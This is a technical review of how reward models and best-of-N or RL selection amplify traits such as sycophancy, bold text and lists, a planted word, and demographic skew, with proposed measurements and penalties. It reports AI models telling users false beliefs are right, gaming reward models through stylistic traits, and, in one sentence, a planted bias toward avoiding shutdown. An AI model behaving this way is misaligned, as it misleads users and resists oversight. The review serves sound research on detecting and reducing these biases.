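Annotators may favour agreement because they share the user's mistake or because agreement feels more supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person is most likely to share the mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking whether annotators agree with one another doesn't remove a bias they share, so such checks wouldn't reveal the problem.

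### Testing the reward gap on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a hint of what the user believes. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

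For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model, without instructing it to agree or correct. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. The same reward model scored the responses in both steps, so these directions aren't surprising. The more useful finding is that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted how selection changed another's.

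A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the researchers used a public checkpoint that others may have trained with a different reward model.

The figure of 30 to 40% is also less precise than it looks. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident tone as well as agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some questions had no false belief to correct, such as one asking for the model's favourite colour. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which might recognise false claims more reliably, though size made little difference among these three.

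### Bold text and lists

Length is the best-studied trait of style. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises the research as showing that responses grow longer during preference training because raters prefer longer ones, and that length accounts for much of the measured improvement.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first tested how few biased labels it takes to change a reward model's preference for a format. They removed every pair that contained the format from a training set. They then added a small number of *near-identical pairs*, each containing the same response with and without the format, and labelled the formatted version as better. The next table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind. Each result for bold text and for lists comes from a separate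 reward model.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

At most a few hundred pairs were enough to produce a strong bias. These pairs are probably unusually effective because the two responses differ only in formatting, so nothing else can explain the label.

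Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model trained with both biases to select among N responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As N grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, given that the reward model scored the formatted version higher in at least 80% of near-identical pairs.

The two measurements can differ this much because near-identical pairs show how consistently a trait raises a reward model's score, but little about how large that effect is relative to everything else that affects the score. In the earlier example of two equally good groups, a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations gave a response from A a 52.8% chance of outscoring one from B. In near-identical pairs, the response with the same bonus would win 100% of the time, because nothing else differs. A language model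 may also format most of its answers to a given prompt in the same way, which gives a selector few differences in formatting to choose between.

Training had a much larger effect on a different Llama model that rarely used bold text at first. Zhang and colleagues used three methods to train it against the same doubly biased reward model. The last column of the table is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

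| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds with new responses each time | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as common, so it would need at least 73 draws per prompt to raise bold text as far as three rounds of DPO did. The one-round and three-round runs used the same total number of prompts. After the first of the three rounds, which used a third of the prompts, the bias was already about as large as in the one-round run. The rest of the growth therefore seems to come from generating and scoring new responses as the policy changes, with the latest policy as the reference model each time.

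The trained models also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, but this may partly reflect the same bias. GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and in the researchers' test GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of near-identical pairs.

### A trait that comes with better answers

A trait can spread even if no labeler likes it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a language model whose better answers contained an irrelevant word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and never used the word. For other prompts, they mostly trained it to give poor answers without the word.

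They then followed the usual RLHF steps. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Only the chosen response mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Human labels for about 1,000 prompts showed a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. The labels recorded which response was better but not why, and the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality.

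Across all test prompts, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 20% with one draw to 60% with best-of-16. Under PPO and DPO, it rose from 19% to 100%. PPO could in principle have learned to give good answers without the word, but the reward model favored the word by an average of 0.6 points in the test pairs, and the KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.001). Measured quality rose along with the bias, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have judged the training run successful.

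The effect didn't depend on the phrase "can you". A model trained to mix the two kinds of response on all prompts used the word in 45.4% of responses. Best-of-2 raised this to 65.0%, and best-of-16 to 97.2%. Best-of-N also increased all nine biases tested in place of the word, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a desire to avoid being shut down.

The word "AI" spread even when the reward model wasn't biased toward it. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had played no part in the experiment. In pairs with similar content, they preferred the response with "AI" only 13 to 30% of the time. Yet when the reward models selected among the first model's responses, the word became more common as N grew. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored responses with the word 4.5 points lower on average when the content was similar. Among the first model's responses, however, those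 with the word scored 31 points higher because they were much better in other ways.

Best-of-16 raised the share of responses with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% even when those responses were only slightly better. When responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

Biased preference data can also increase the trait in a model whose better answers aren't more likely to show it. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them in PPO on two ordinary models. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, Qwen3-4B mentioned "AI" in 21.4% of its responses, up from 10.0% before training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. These increases are much smaller than in the first model, where the word was correlated with quality and the share rose to 100%.

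To find out how much biased data this takes, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen response had the word into an ordinary preference dataset. Best-of-N visibly increased the bias when such pairs made up 5% of the data, but not at 3%. At 5%, the effect was comparable to that of the original dataset, where such pairs made up 41%. Zhang and colleagues needed far less biased data, probably because their pairs differed only in formatting. In Hahm and colleagues' pairs, quality already explains most of the labels, so learning about the word improves the reward model's predictions less.

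The researchers deliberately built the link between the word and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Weaker links seem likely. For instance, answers with lists may tend to be more thorough.

### Telling the sources apart

A developer who finds a growing trait can compare three measurements. The first two are people's judgments and the reward model's judgments of the same near-identical pairs of responses. The third is the average score difference between the policy's own outputs with the trait and those without it.

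| Source of the growth | People, near-identical pairs | Reward model, near-identical pairs | Reward model, policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Favour the trait | Favours the trait | Higher scores with the trait |
| Reward model overgeneralises | Neutral or against | Favours the trait | Usually higher scores with the trait |
| Trait goes with quality | Neutral or against | Neutral or against | Higher scores with the trait |

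A bias can have more than one source. In *Alignment Tampering*, the link with quality came first, and the reward model then overgeneralised from it. The third measurement suggests that the link with quality mattered more. On the policy's own responses, the biased reward model scored those with "AI" 8.5 points higher on average, but the bonus for the word itself was only about 0.6 points. This explains why the bias kept growing after the biased reward model was replaced with an unbiased one. Methods that correct the reward model, such as *BiasReducer* (2026), are therefore a poor fit for a trait that spreads because it accompanies better answers.

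The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any list pairs had almost no preference for lists on near-identical pairs (51.0%). Selecting with it still made lists more common as N grew, presumably because they came with something else the model rewarded, such as length or detail.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide evidence of overgeneralisation in ordinary reward models. In their pairs of near-identical responses, the five traits they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. The opposite signs matter because a difference in strength alone would prove little. A reward model with even a tiny bonus for a trait chooses the same way every time, while people vary. The results for jargon suggest how this overgeneralisation might happen. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4%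 of the time, perhaps because jargon often accompanied real expertise. When the researchers added jargon without adding expertise, people no longer favoured it to the same degree, but the reward models did.

Near-identical pairs are hard to make because rewriting a response to add a trait changes other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting each response twice, once to add the trait and once to remove it again, so that both versions had been rewritten. For sycophancy, near-identical pairs don't exist, because changing a response from correcting a false belief to endorsing it also changes other content.

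OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

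That comparison used the model's own outputs, so it showed a reward gap but not its cause. The reward may have favoured the words themselves or the more playful writing in which they appeared. The habit also spread to prompts that the reward didn't cover. Goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI later found many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The formulas for best-of-N and ideal RL treat each prompt separately, so they don't predict this spread.

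### When selection makes a trait rarer

Selection also removes traits that lower the score, and which traits those are depends on the reward model. In the near-identical pairs from *From Lists to Emojis*, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time, while one derived from the chat model Zephyr preferred it 37.5% of the time. Another, FsfairX, preferred the version with emojis in 15% of pairs. Selecting with FsfairX should therefore make emojis rarer, unless better answers tend to contain them.

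Hahm and colleagues observed a small decline of this kind when they used SARM, one of their four unbiased reward models, to select responses from the two ordinary models before PPO. As N rose from 4 to 16, the share of selected responses that mentioned "AI" fell from 15.6% to 13.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 17.6% to 14.8% with Llama-3.2-3B. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are consistent with SARM's preference for responses without the word.

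Best-of-N can remove a trait much more thoroughly than it can spread one, because it can make a trait at most N times as common but has no such limit on making it rarer. If responses with the trait always lose to responses without it, the selector picks one only when all N draws have the trait. A trait found in half of all responses would then appear in about 6% of best-of-4 picks and about one in 65,000 best-of-16 picks.

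If better answers tend to have a trait, selection makes the trait rarer only when the penalty for it outweighs the difference in quality. Skywork-Reward-V2 would have had to penalize the word "AI" by roughly 31 more points to cancel the word's advantage in the first model's responses. Selection would then have made the word rarer by returning worse answers, because that model seldom gave good answers without it.

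Sycophancy can also increase on some prompts while the average rate falls. Suppose 35% of prompts have a positive reward gap for sycophancy, which is in the middle of the range that Shapira and colleagues found, and the reference model agrees with the user half of the time on every prompt. If selection raises agreement to 80% on those prompts and lowers it to 30% on the rest, the overall rate falls from 50% to 47.5%, even though people with certain misconceptions are told they are right far more often than before.

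## Does selection amplify demographic skew?

Selection can spread demographic traits, such as the gender of the doctor in a generated picture or the dialect of a reply. Research on demographic bias in reward models covers three questions that are easy to confuse. Some studies test whose preferences a reward model matches, for instance whether its scores fit older users' preferences as often as younger users'. Others measure which groups or dialects it scores higher. Very few examine which groups appear in the selected outputs, although only these studies can show whether selection amplifies a skew.

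Three questions need separate answers: whether a reward model agrees equally often with different groups of people, whether it scores pictures of different groups equally, and whether selection changes who appears in the outputs. Suppose men and women both prefer pictures of male doctors, and a reward model has learned this preference. It agrees with both groups equally often, yet it scores male doctors higher. If the image model draws only male doctors, this score gap has no effect on the outputs, because there are no pictures of female doctors to reject.

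### Equal average scores, unequal shares

A reward model can give two groups the same average score and still favour one of them in selection. Suppose half of the reference model's responses concern group A and half concern group B. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. The difference between a random B score and a random A score is normal with mean 0, so each group wins half the cross-group pairs. A pairwise test would find no bias. The gap in mean reward is also zero, so the straight-line approximation for weak RL pressure predicts no change.

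At a score of s, the ratio of B responses to A responses is exp(0.0868 × s²)/1.1. The ratio is 0.91 at the average score, 1.29 at a score of 2 and 1.99 at a score of 3. B therefore has more of the highest scores (and more of the lowest, which the selector doesn't pick).

| Draws | B's share of the selected outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 61% |
| 256 | 67% |

With 256 draws, widening the spread by 10% has a larger effect than shifting the average by 0.1 did in the earlier example, where the favoured group's share reached 57%. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the average of exp(s/β) is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so the ideal RL policy multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.105/β²). At a KL divergence of 4.55 nats, the same as best-of-256, B's share is 69%.

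The effect is well known from research on hiring and college admissions. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies candidates from two groups with the same distribution of true quality. The decision maker's estimates are unbiased but noisier for one group, perhaps because recruiters know less about foreign schools than domestic ones. If the decision maker picks the highest estimates and accepts fewer than half of the candidates, the group with the less noisy estimates is under-represented. The paper's main theorem is that forcing equal selection rates in this case always raises the average quality of those selected.

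To check this in the example, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the reward model scores A responses exactly but adds noise to the scores of B responses. An A response with a score of 3 then has a quality of 3, while B responses with the same score have an average quality of 2.48. The table compares three ways of picking one response from 256.

| What the selector compares | B's share | Average true quality |
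|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 67% | 2.64 |
| Each response's rank within its own group | 50% | 2.70 |
| Expected quality, given score and group | 33% | 2.72 |

The last row shows a decision maker who knows how noisy each group's estimates are, a case Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) added in an extended version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. This case gives the highest quality but reverses the skew. The decision maker discounts high scores in B for noise, so B's responses seldom rank first, although they are just as good as A's.

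B's scores could also spread more widely because its responses vary more in quality. If so, and if the reward model scores every response exactly, selecting by raw score gives an average quality of 2.99, and ranking within groups lowers it to 2.97. The score distributions are the same as when the extra spread is noise, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether B's larger share reflects noise or better responses.

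### What happens to the people in generated images

The most direct evidence that optimisation changes demographic shares comes from image models, which turn random noise into pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a method called ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise in 100 small steps, each in the direction that raises a reward model's score. The image model's weights stay the same.

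The researchers tested five reward models on three fast image generators. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from people's choices between images, CLIP measures how well an image matches its caption, and the Aesthetic predictor rates the image without considering the caption. As a control, the researchers also optimised a simple formula based on the amount of fine detail in the image, which uses no training data.

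For prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", the researchers searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, which gave 1,800 images. They then optimised each image and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after, by comparing the image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. The first column of figures below comes directly from the study, and the other two follow from its transition rates.

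| Reward model | Black subjects who became White | White share of all subjects | Female share of all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | – | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| HPS | 86.1% | 94.8% | 47.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 90.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 66.8% | 42.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Aesthetic | 5.7% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Control | 10.4% | 61.2% | 45.8% |

With HPS and ImageReward, nearly all subjects ended up White. ImageReward also turned 39% of the women into men, but only 10% of the men into women. By contrast, PickScore turned 16% of White subjects Black, and the Aesthetic predictor lowered the White share by 18 percentage points. The control left the overall racial shares almost unchanged, but it did change some individual images, and a third of Latino subjects became White. Some of the individual changes under the reward models may therefore come from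 classification errors or the optimisation process itself.

PickScore hardly changed the share of women in the outputs, but it changed how they looked. In a separate test, Magid and colleagues used prompts that specified a gender and often an everyday activity, such as holding a book. When they optimised for PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

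To look for the cause, the researchers scored sets of closely matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. For each prompt, they fitted a regression that predicted the score from race, gender and the combination of the two. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, an average of 27 named an occupation. Reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. The exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female occupations in which men scored higher. The differences were smaller when the image showed a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because these images gave better evidence of the person's job.

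HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". This is consistent with their results in the optimisation experiment. PickScore's rankings showed a weaker pattern in the same direction, yet optimising for PickScore lowered the share of White people. The two experiments used different images and prompts, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a score gap on matched images can poorly predict the effect of optimisation.

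Magid and colleagues conclude that any system that uses these reward models, including best-of-N, applies a demographically skewed filter. That seems likely, but they didn't test best-of-N. ReNO can steer towards images that random draws would almost never produce, so best-of-N may have smaller effects. The starting mix was also artificial, because the researchers had searched for particular groups. The classifier relies on CLIP, and PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the classifier and the reward models may share some errors.

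### Whose preferences text reward models match

For text, most of the evidence concerns agreement between reward models and people. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot responses and reported their demographics. For each of nine reward models, they measured how often the model and users in each demographic group preferred the same response, then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

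| Attribute | Gap in agreement, in percentage points | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |

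These gaps are hard to compare across attributes. By chance alone, the gap between the best and worst of ten groups will usually be larger than the gap between two groups, especially when the groups are small. One reward model's 10.1-point gap for religion wasn't statistically significant. The gaps for ethnicity and location are more convincing because they were significant for nearly every reward model.

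*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to US opinion surveys. The reward models scored each multiple-choice answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. When the groups were ranked by how closely each reward model matched them, the order was fairly similar across reward models (the average Spearman correlation was 0.67). The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. How closely the reward models matched people overall depended mainly on the reward model. This may partly reflect the conversion, since scores that differ little become nearly equal percentages.

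Elle argues that the ranking is what matters, because reward models with the same preference rankings would train the same language model. That is right for best-of-N but not for RL, where the size of the score differences also affects the result. Even if a reward model matched one group's opinions perfectly, we wouldn't know how often a language model would express them, because that also depends on what the language model writes without the reward model's influence.

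### Which groups and dialects score higher

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the average scores. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, lower than those written as a man (−5.57) or a woman (−5.47). The answers reflect GPT-4o's impressions of each group, which may be stereotypes. We also have only the averages, not the spread of scores, so we can't calculate which answers best-of-N would select.

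In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States and Canada. They removed the programming items from RewardBench and used rules to translate the remaining 1,843 into AAL. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. All 17 scored the mainstream English version of a response higher than the AAL version, even when the prompt was in AAL. These scores reward a language model for answering AAL speakers in a different dialect from their own.

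Results on human-written text were much more mixed. In 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream English equivalents, nine reward models scored the AAL version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The pairs had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot responses, so they are a weak test of how reward models behave in practice. But in the automatically translated text, the reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect, since AAL speakers rated the output of one of the two translation methods at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

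If the language model almost never uses AAL, even a large penalty will hardly change its outputs. The penalty matters more when a user asks for a reply in AAL and the candidates vary in how closely they follow that request.

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the group fairness of reward models when each group has different prompts. Their groups were researchers in eight academic fields. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the real abstract. Average scores differed significantly between fields for all eight reward models. Song and colleagues call this unfair because they assume the abstracts are equally good.

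The design can't separate group from topic. More fundamentally, Bradley-Terry training never compares responses to different prompts, so it leaves each prompt's average score arbitrary. Physics and economics prompts can therefore have different averages for no meaningful reason, with no effect on selection or RL. The finding that the two highest-ranked reward models were the fairest is also doubtful, because it relies on dividing the largest difference between fields by the average score, and the scores have an arbitrary zero point. On a standard test of group differences, which doesn't depend on the zero point, the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences of the eight models.

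None of these studies measured each group's share of the selected responses. Best-of-N experiments on text have tracked other traits as N grows, and *BiasReducer* measured unnecessary verbosity at up to 256 draws. No text study appears to have done the same for demographic groups. The audits give good reason to expect some skew, but its size and, in some cases, the group it favours remain unmeasured.

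### A reward model that penalises biased reasoning

Selection can also reduce disparities. The covariance identity from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers decreases as well as increases, so selecting with a reward model that gives biased reasoning low scores should make that reasoning rarer. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, tested this on decisions about people.

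Llama models reasoned through questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each of 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. A small model trained on these labels scored the fairness of each step in new reasoning. For each decision, a language model wrote 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The system averaged the step scores in each chain to get r, then took a vote in which each chain's answer had a weight proportional to exp(r/0.2).

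In one example, the language model had to judge whether a defendant was likely to reoffend. One line of reasoning used the defendant's race as a risk factor, led to the answer that the risk was high, and scored 0.70. Another treated race as neutral, led to the answer that the risk was low, and scored 0.93. The second answer therefore counted about 3.2 times as much as the first.

The researchers tested the method on predicting reoffending, moderating online comments and identifying people's occupations from short biographies. For reoffending, the gap between Black and white defendants in how often the system wrongly predicted that they would reoffend fell by 25 to 75%, with no loss of accuracy. In comment moderation, the difference in error rates between comments mentioning Christians and those mentioning Muslims started above 60 percentage points and fell by more than 10 points, while accuracy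 rose by about 4 points. An ordinary majority vote over the same 32 answers widened this gap, so drawing more samples doesn't remove bias by itself.

The method is limited by the quality of its labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators (three of the paper's authors) on 75% of steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. It sometimes marked steps as biased just for mentioning a group, and sometimes missed implicit biases. The fairness model also weights every step equally. In one case, it scored reasoning that relied on a racial stereotype (0.745) almost the same as reasoning that mentioned the stereotype but reached its conclusion on other grounds (0.744). With a different language model, Mistral-7B, the method did worse than majority voting on one of the two measures of disparity in the reoffending task and better on the other.

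These experiments show that weighting answers by a suitable score can reduce the disparity in error rates between groups of people being judged. They did not measure each group's share of generated text, so they don't show that the method would correct a skew in who appears in stories or pictures.

Li and colleagues instead changed the reward model, training it to give similar scores to answers from different groups. For one reward model, the average gap in agreement across the nine attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions fell from 84.9% to 73.9%, so this approach can make a reward model worse at its main task.

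### The right baseline

Whether selection amplifies a skew depends on what we compare a group's share of the selected outputs with. The simplest baseline is the group's share of the reference model's outputs, since this isolates the effect of selection. But the reference model may already be skewed. Magid and colleagues searched for suitable starting noise partly because image models seldom draw a diverse range of people when the prompt leaves race and gender open. Suppose 40% of the people in an occupation are women, the reference model draws women 20% of the time, and selection raises this to 25%. Selection has reduced the skew, but women are still under-represented compared with the occupation.

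The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, also starts from the candidates. One group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In the example with unequal spreads, A's selection rate is just under 80% of B's with 16 draws, and 50% with 256. The rule is convenient, but it was written for job applicants, who benefit from being chosen. Responses don't benefit, and showing a group more often isn't always good for that group. For example, PickScore favours sexualised pictures of women, and showing more of those wouldn't be an improvement.

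Real-world statistics could also be the baseline, but matching them reproduces existing inequalities, and a global product has no single population to match. An equal split avoids having to choose a population, but it can be clearly wrong for prompts about a particular place or period. For stories and stock photographs, where many answers are equally suitable, a developer could reasonably aim for more variety than there is in either the reference model's outputs or the workforce.

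As with sycophancy, an overall figure can hide changes on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose women are 30% of the engineers and 70% of the nurses that a reference model generates, and selection doubles the odds of each occupation's majority gender. Women then make up 18% of the engineers and 82% of the nurses. If both prompts are equally common, women's overall share is 50% both before and after selection.

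If groups differ in response quality, some change in their shares may be justified. In the example with unequal spreads, a perfect scorer would also give B a 67% share if B's responses really vary more in quality, but that share is partly an error if the extra spread is noise. Using quality as the baseline requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's bias, and there may be no such measure for opinions.

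Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The user's own dialect seems a natural baseline, then, but may not be what the user wants from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues recommend letting the communities concerned choose, though members of those communities also differ in what they want.

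## What should be measured, and what reduces the problem?

Pairwise tests need a lot of data to detect a small preference. In the earlier example of two equally good groups, the reward model scored the response from A higher 52.8% of the time. Suppose a developer collects n pairs with one response from each group. If the reward model had no preference, A's share of wins would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer reports a preference when A's share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

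0.028 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

which gives √n = 50 and n = 2,500.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Even if every prompt supplied a suitable pair, the test would detect the preference only 68% of the time. If a tenth of them did, that would fall to about 12%. Benchmark pairs also differ in quality by design, which hides a small preference for a trait.

The selected outputs can reveal the same bias with less data. With normal scores, best-of-256 raises A's share to 57%, and by the same calculation, about 400 selected responses are enough to distinguish this from 50%. With exponential scores, A's share is only 51.5% and the test needs about 8,700 responses, but the bias then does much less harm.

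### Testing the selected outputs

Such a test needs a few hundred prompts that resemble real use and, for each one, a large pool of responses, say 1,024, from the model that will generate the candidates. All the reward models score the same pool, so any difference in the selected responses comes from the reward models. *BiasReducer* compares original and edited reward models this way.

There is no need to draw new responses for each N. Coste and colleagues use a formula that averages over every possible set of N responses from the pool. Sort the M responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest. The response in position i wins when the set contains it and the other N − 1 members all rank below it. Its weight is therefore

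C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Multiplying each response's quality by its weight and adding up the results gives the expected quality under best-of-2. For the selected share of a trait, replace quality with 1 for responses that have the trait and 0 for the rest.

The pool should be several times larger than the largest N. With a pool of 256 responses, the best-of-256 estimate depends on a single response per prompt. With 1,024, the estimate is about as precise as one from seven independent picks, whereas splitting the pool into four batches would give only four picks. Few of the responses need judging at N = 256, because the 16 highest-scoring ones carry 99% of the weight. Smaller values of N spread the weight over more responses, so the developer can instead judge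 a random sample drawn in proportion to the weights.

Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with two reward models. At that rate, 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts would take about 29 GPU hours. Their language model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and a large commercial model would need far more GPU time.

For N from 1 to 256, the developer then plots the selected outputs' average score, their average quality according to an independent judge, and the share of them that have each trait. Plotting each kind of prompt separately helps because opposite changes can cancel in the average.

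Regression to the mean produces some gap between the score and quality curves, so a steady ratio between the two gains does not indicate a problem. If quality levels off while the score keeps rising, the reward model's scores no longer distinguish the better responses among the top ones, and extra draws are wasted. Wahi describes a similar case from prompt optimisation. Adding a judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

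A fall in quality as N grows is the clearest warning. The simplest response is to use an N below the point where quality peaks, although that point may vary between kinds of prompt. If quality and a trait rise together, the curves alone don't show whether the reward model favours the trait or better answers tend to have it. The near-identical pairs described earlier can help distinguish these explanations.

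### What RL still requires

In principle, weighting the pool by exp(s/β) also predicts the result of ideal RL, but the prediction soon depends on very few responses as the KL divergence grows. With normally distributed scores and a pool of 1,024 responses, the effective sample size is about 380 at 0.5 nats and only 19 at 2 nats. By 4.5 nats, the highest few scores largely determine the prediction.

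In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that RL moved their policies much further from the reference model than best-of-N did. In some RL runs, scores from a larger reward model, used to measure quality, fell while the training score was still rising. Different reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also diverged more as training went on.

A developer who uses RL therefore has to repeat the measurements during training, with new responses from each saved version of the policy. The prompts should include some that the reward model never scored in training, since habits the policy learns can spread to those too. Reward variance is worth tracking because low variance slows learning. It takes more than one training run to see how much of the result is due to chance.

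### The smallest penalty that stops a trait from growing

Choosing at random among the top-scoring responses limits the damage from inflated scores, and refining rubrics improves the ranking of good responses. Neither correction targets a particular trait. If the problem is a known trait, a developer can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every response that has it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that keeps ideal RL from making a trait more common than it was in the reference model. RL multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s/β) among responses with and without it. Subtracting λ from the scores of responses with the trait divides m₁ by exp(λ/β). The odds stay the same when

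λ = β × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the trait isn't growing and the penalty is zero. By Theorem 6, the corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RL policy of all the policies that show the trait no more often than the reference model does.

In the earlier example, annotators chose the agreeing response 55% of the time, which gave agreement an advantage of 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, RL raised its share from 20% to 65%. The ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.4 = 0.2 points. This cancels the advantage, and the share stays at 20%.

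Here the penalty equals the reward gap because both groups' scores have the same spread. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, the reward gap is zero, yet RL at β = 0.5 raises B's share from 50% to 60%. A penalty of 0.21 points prevents this. The right penalty also depends on β, so a developer has to recalculate it whenever the optimisation pressure changes.

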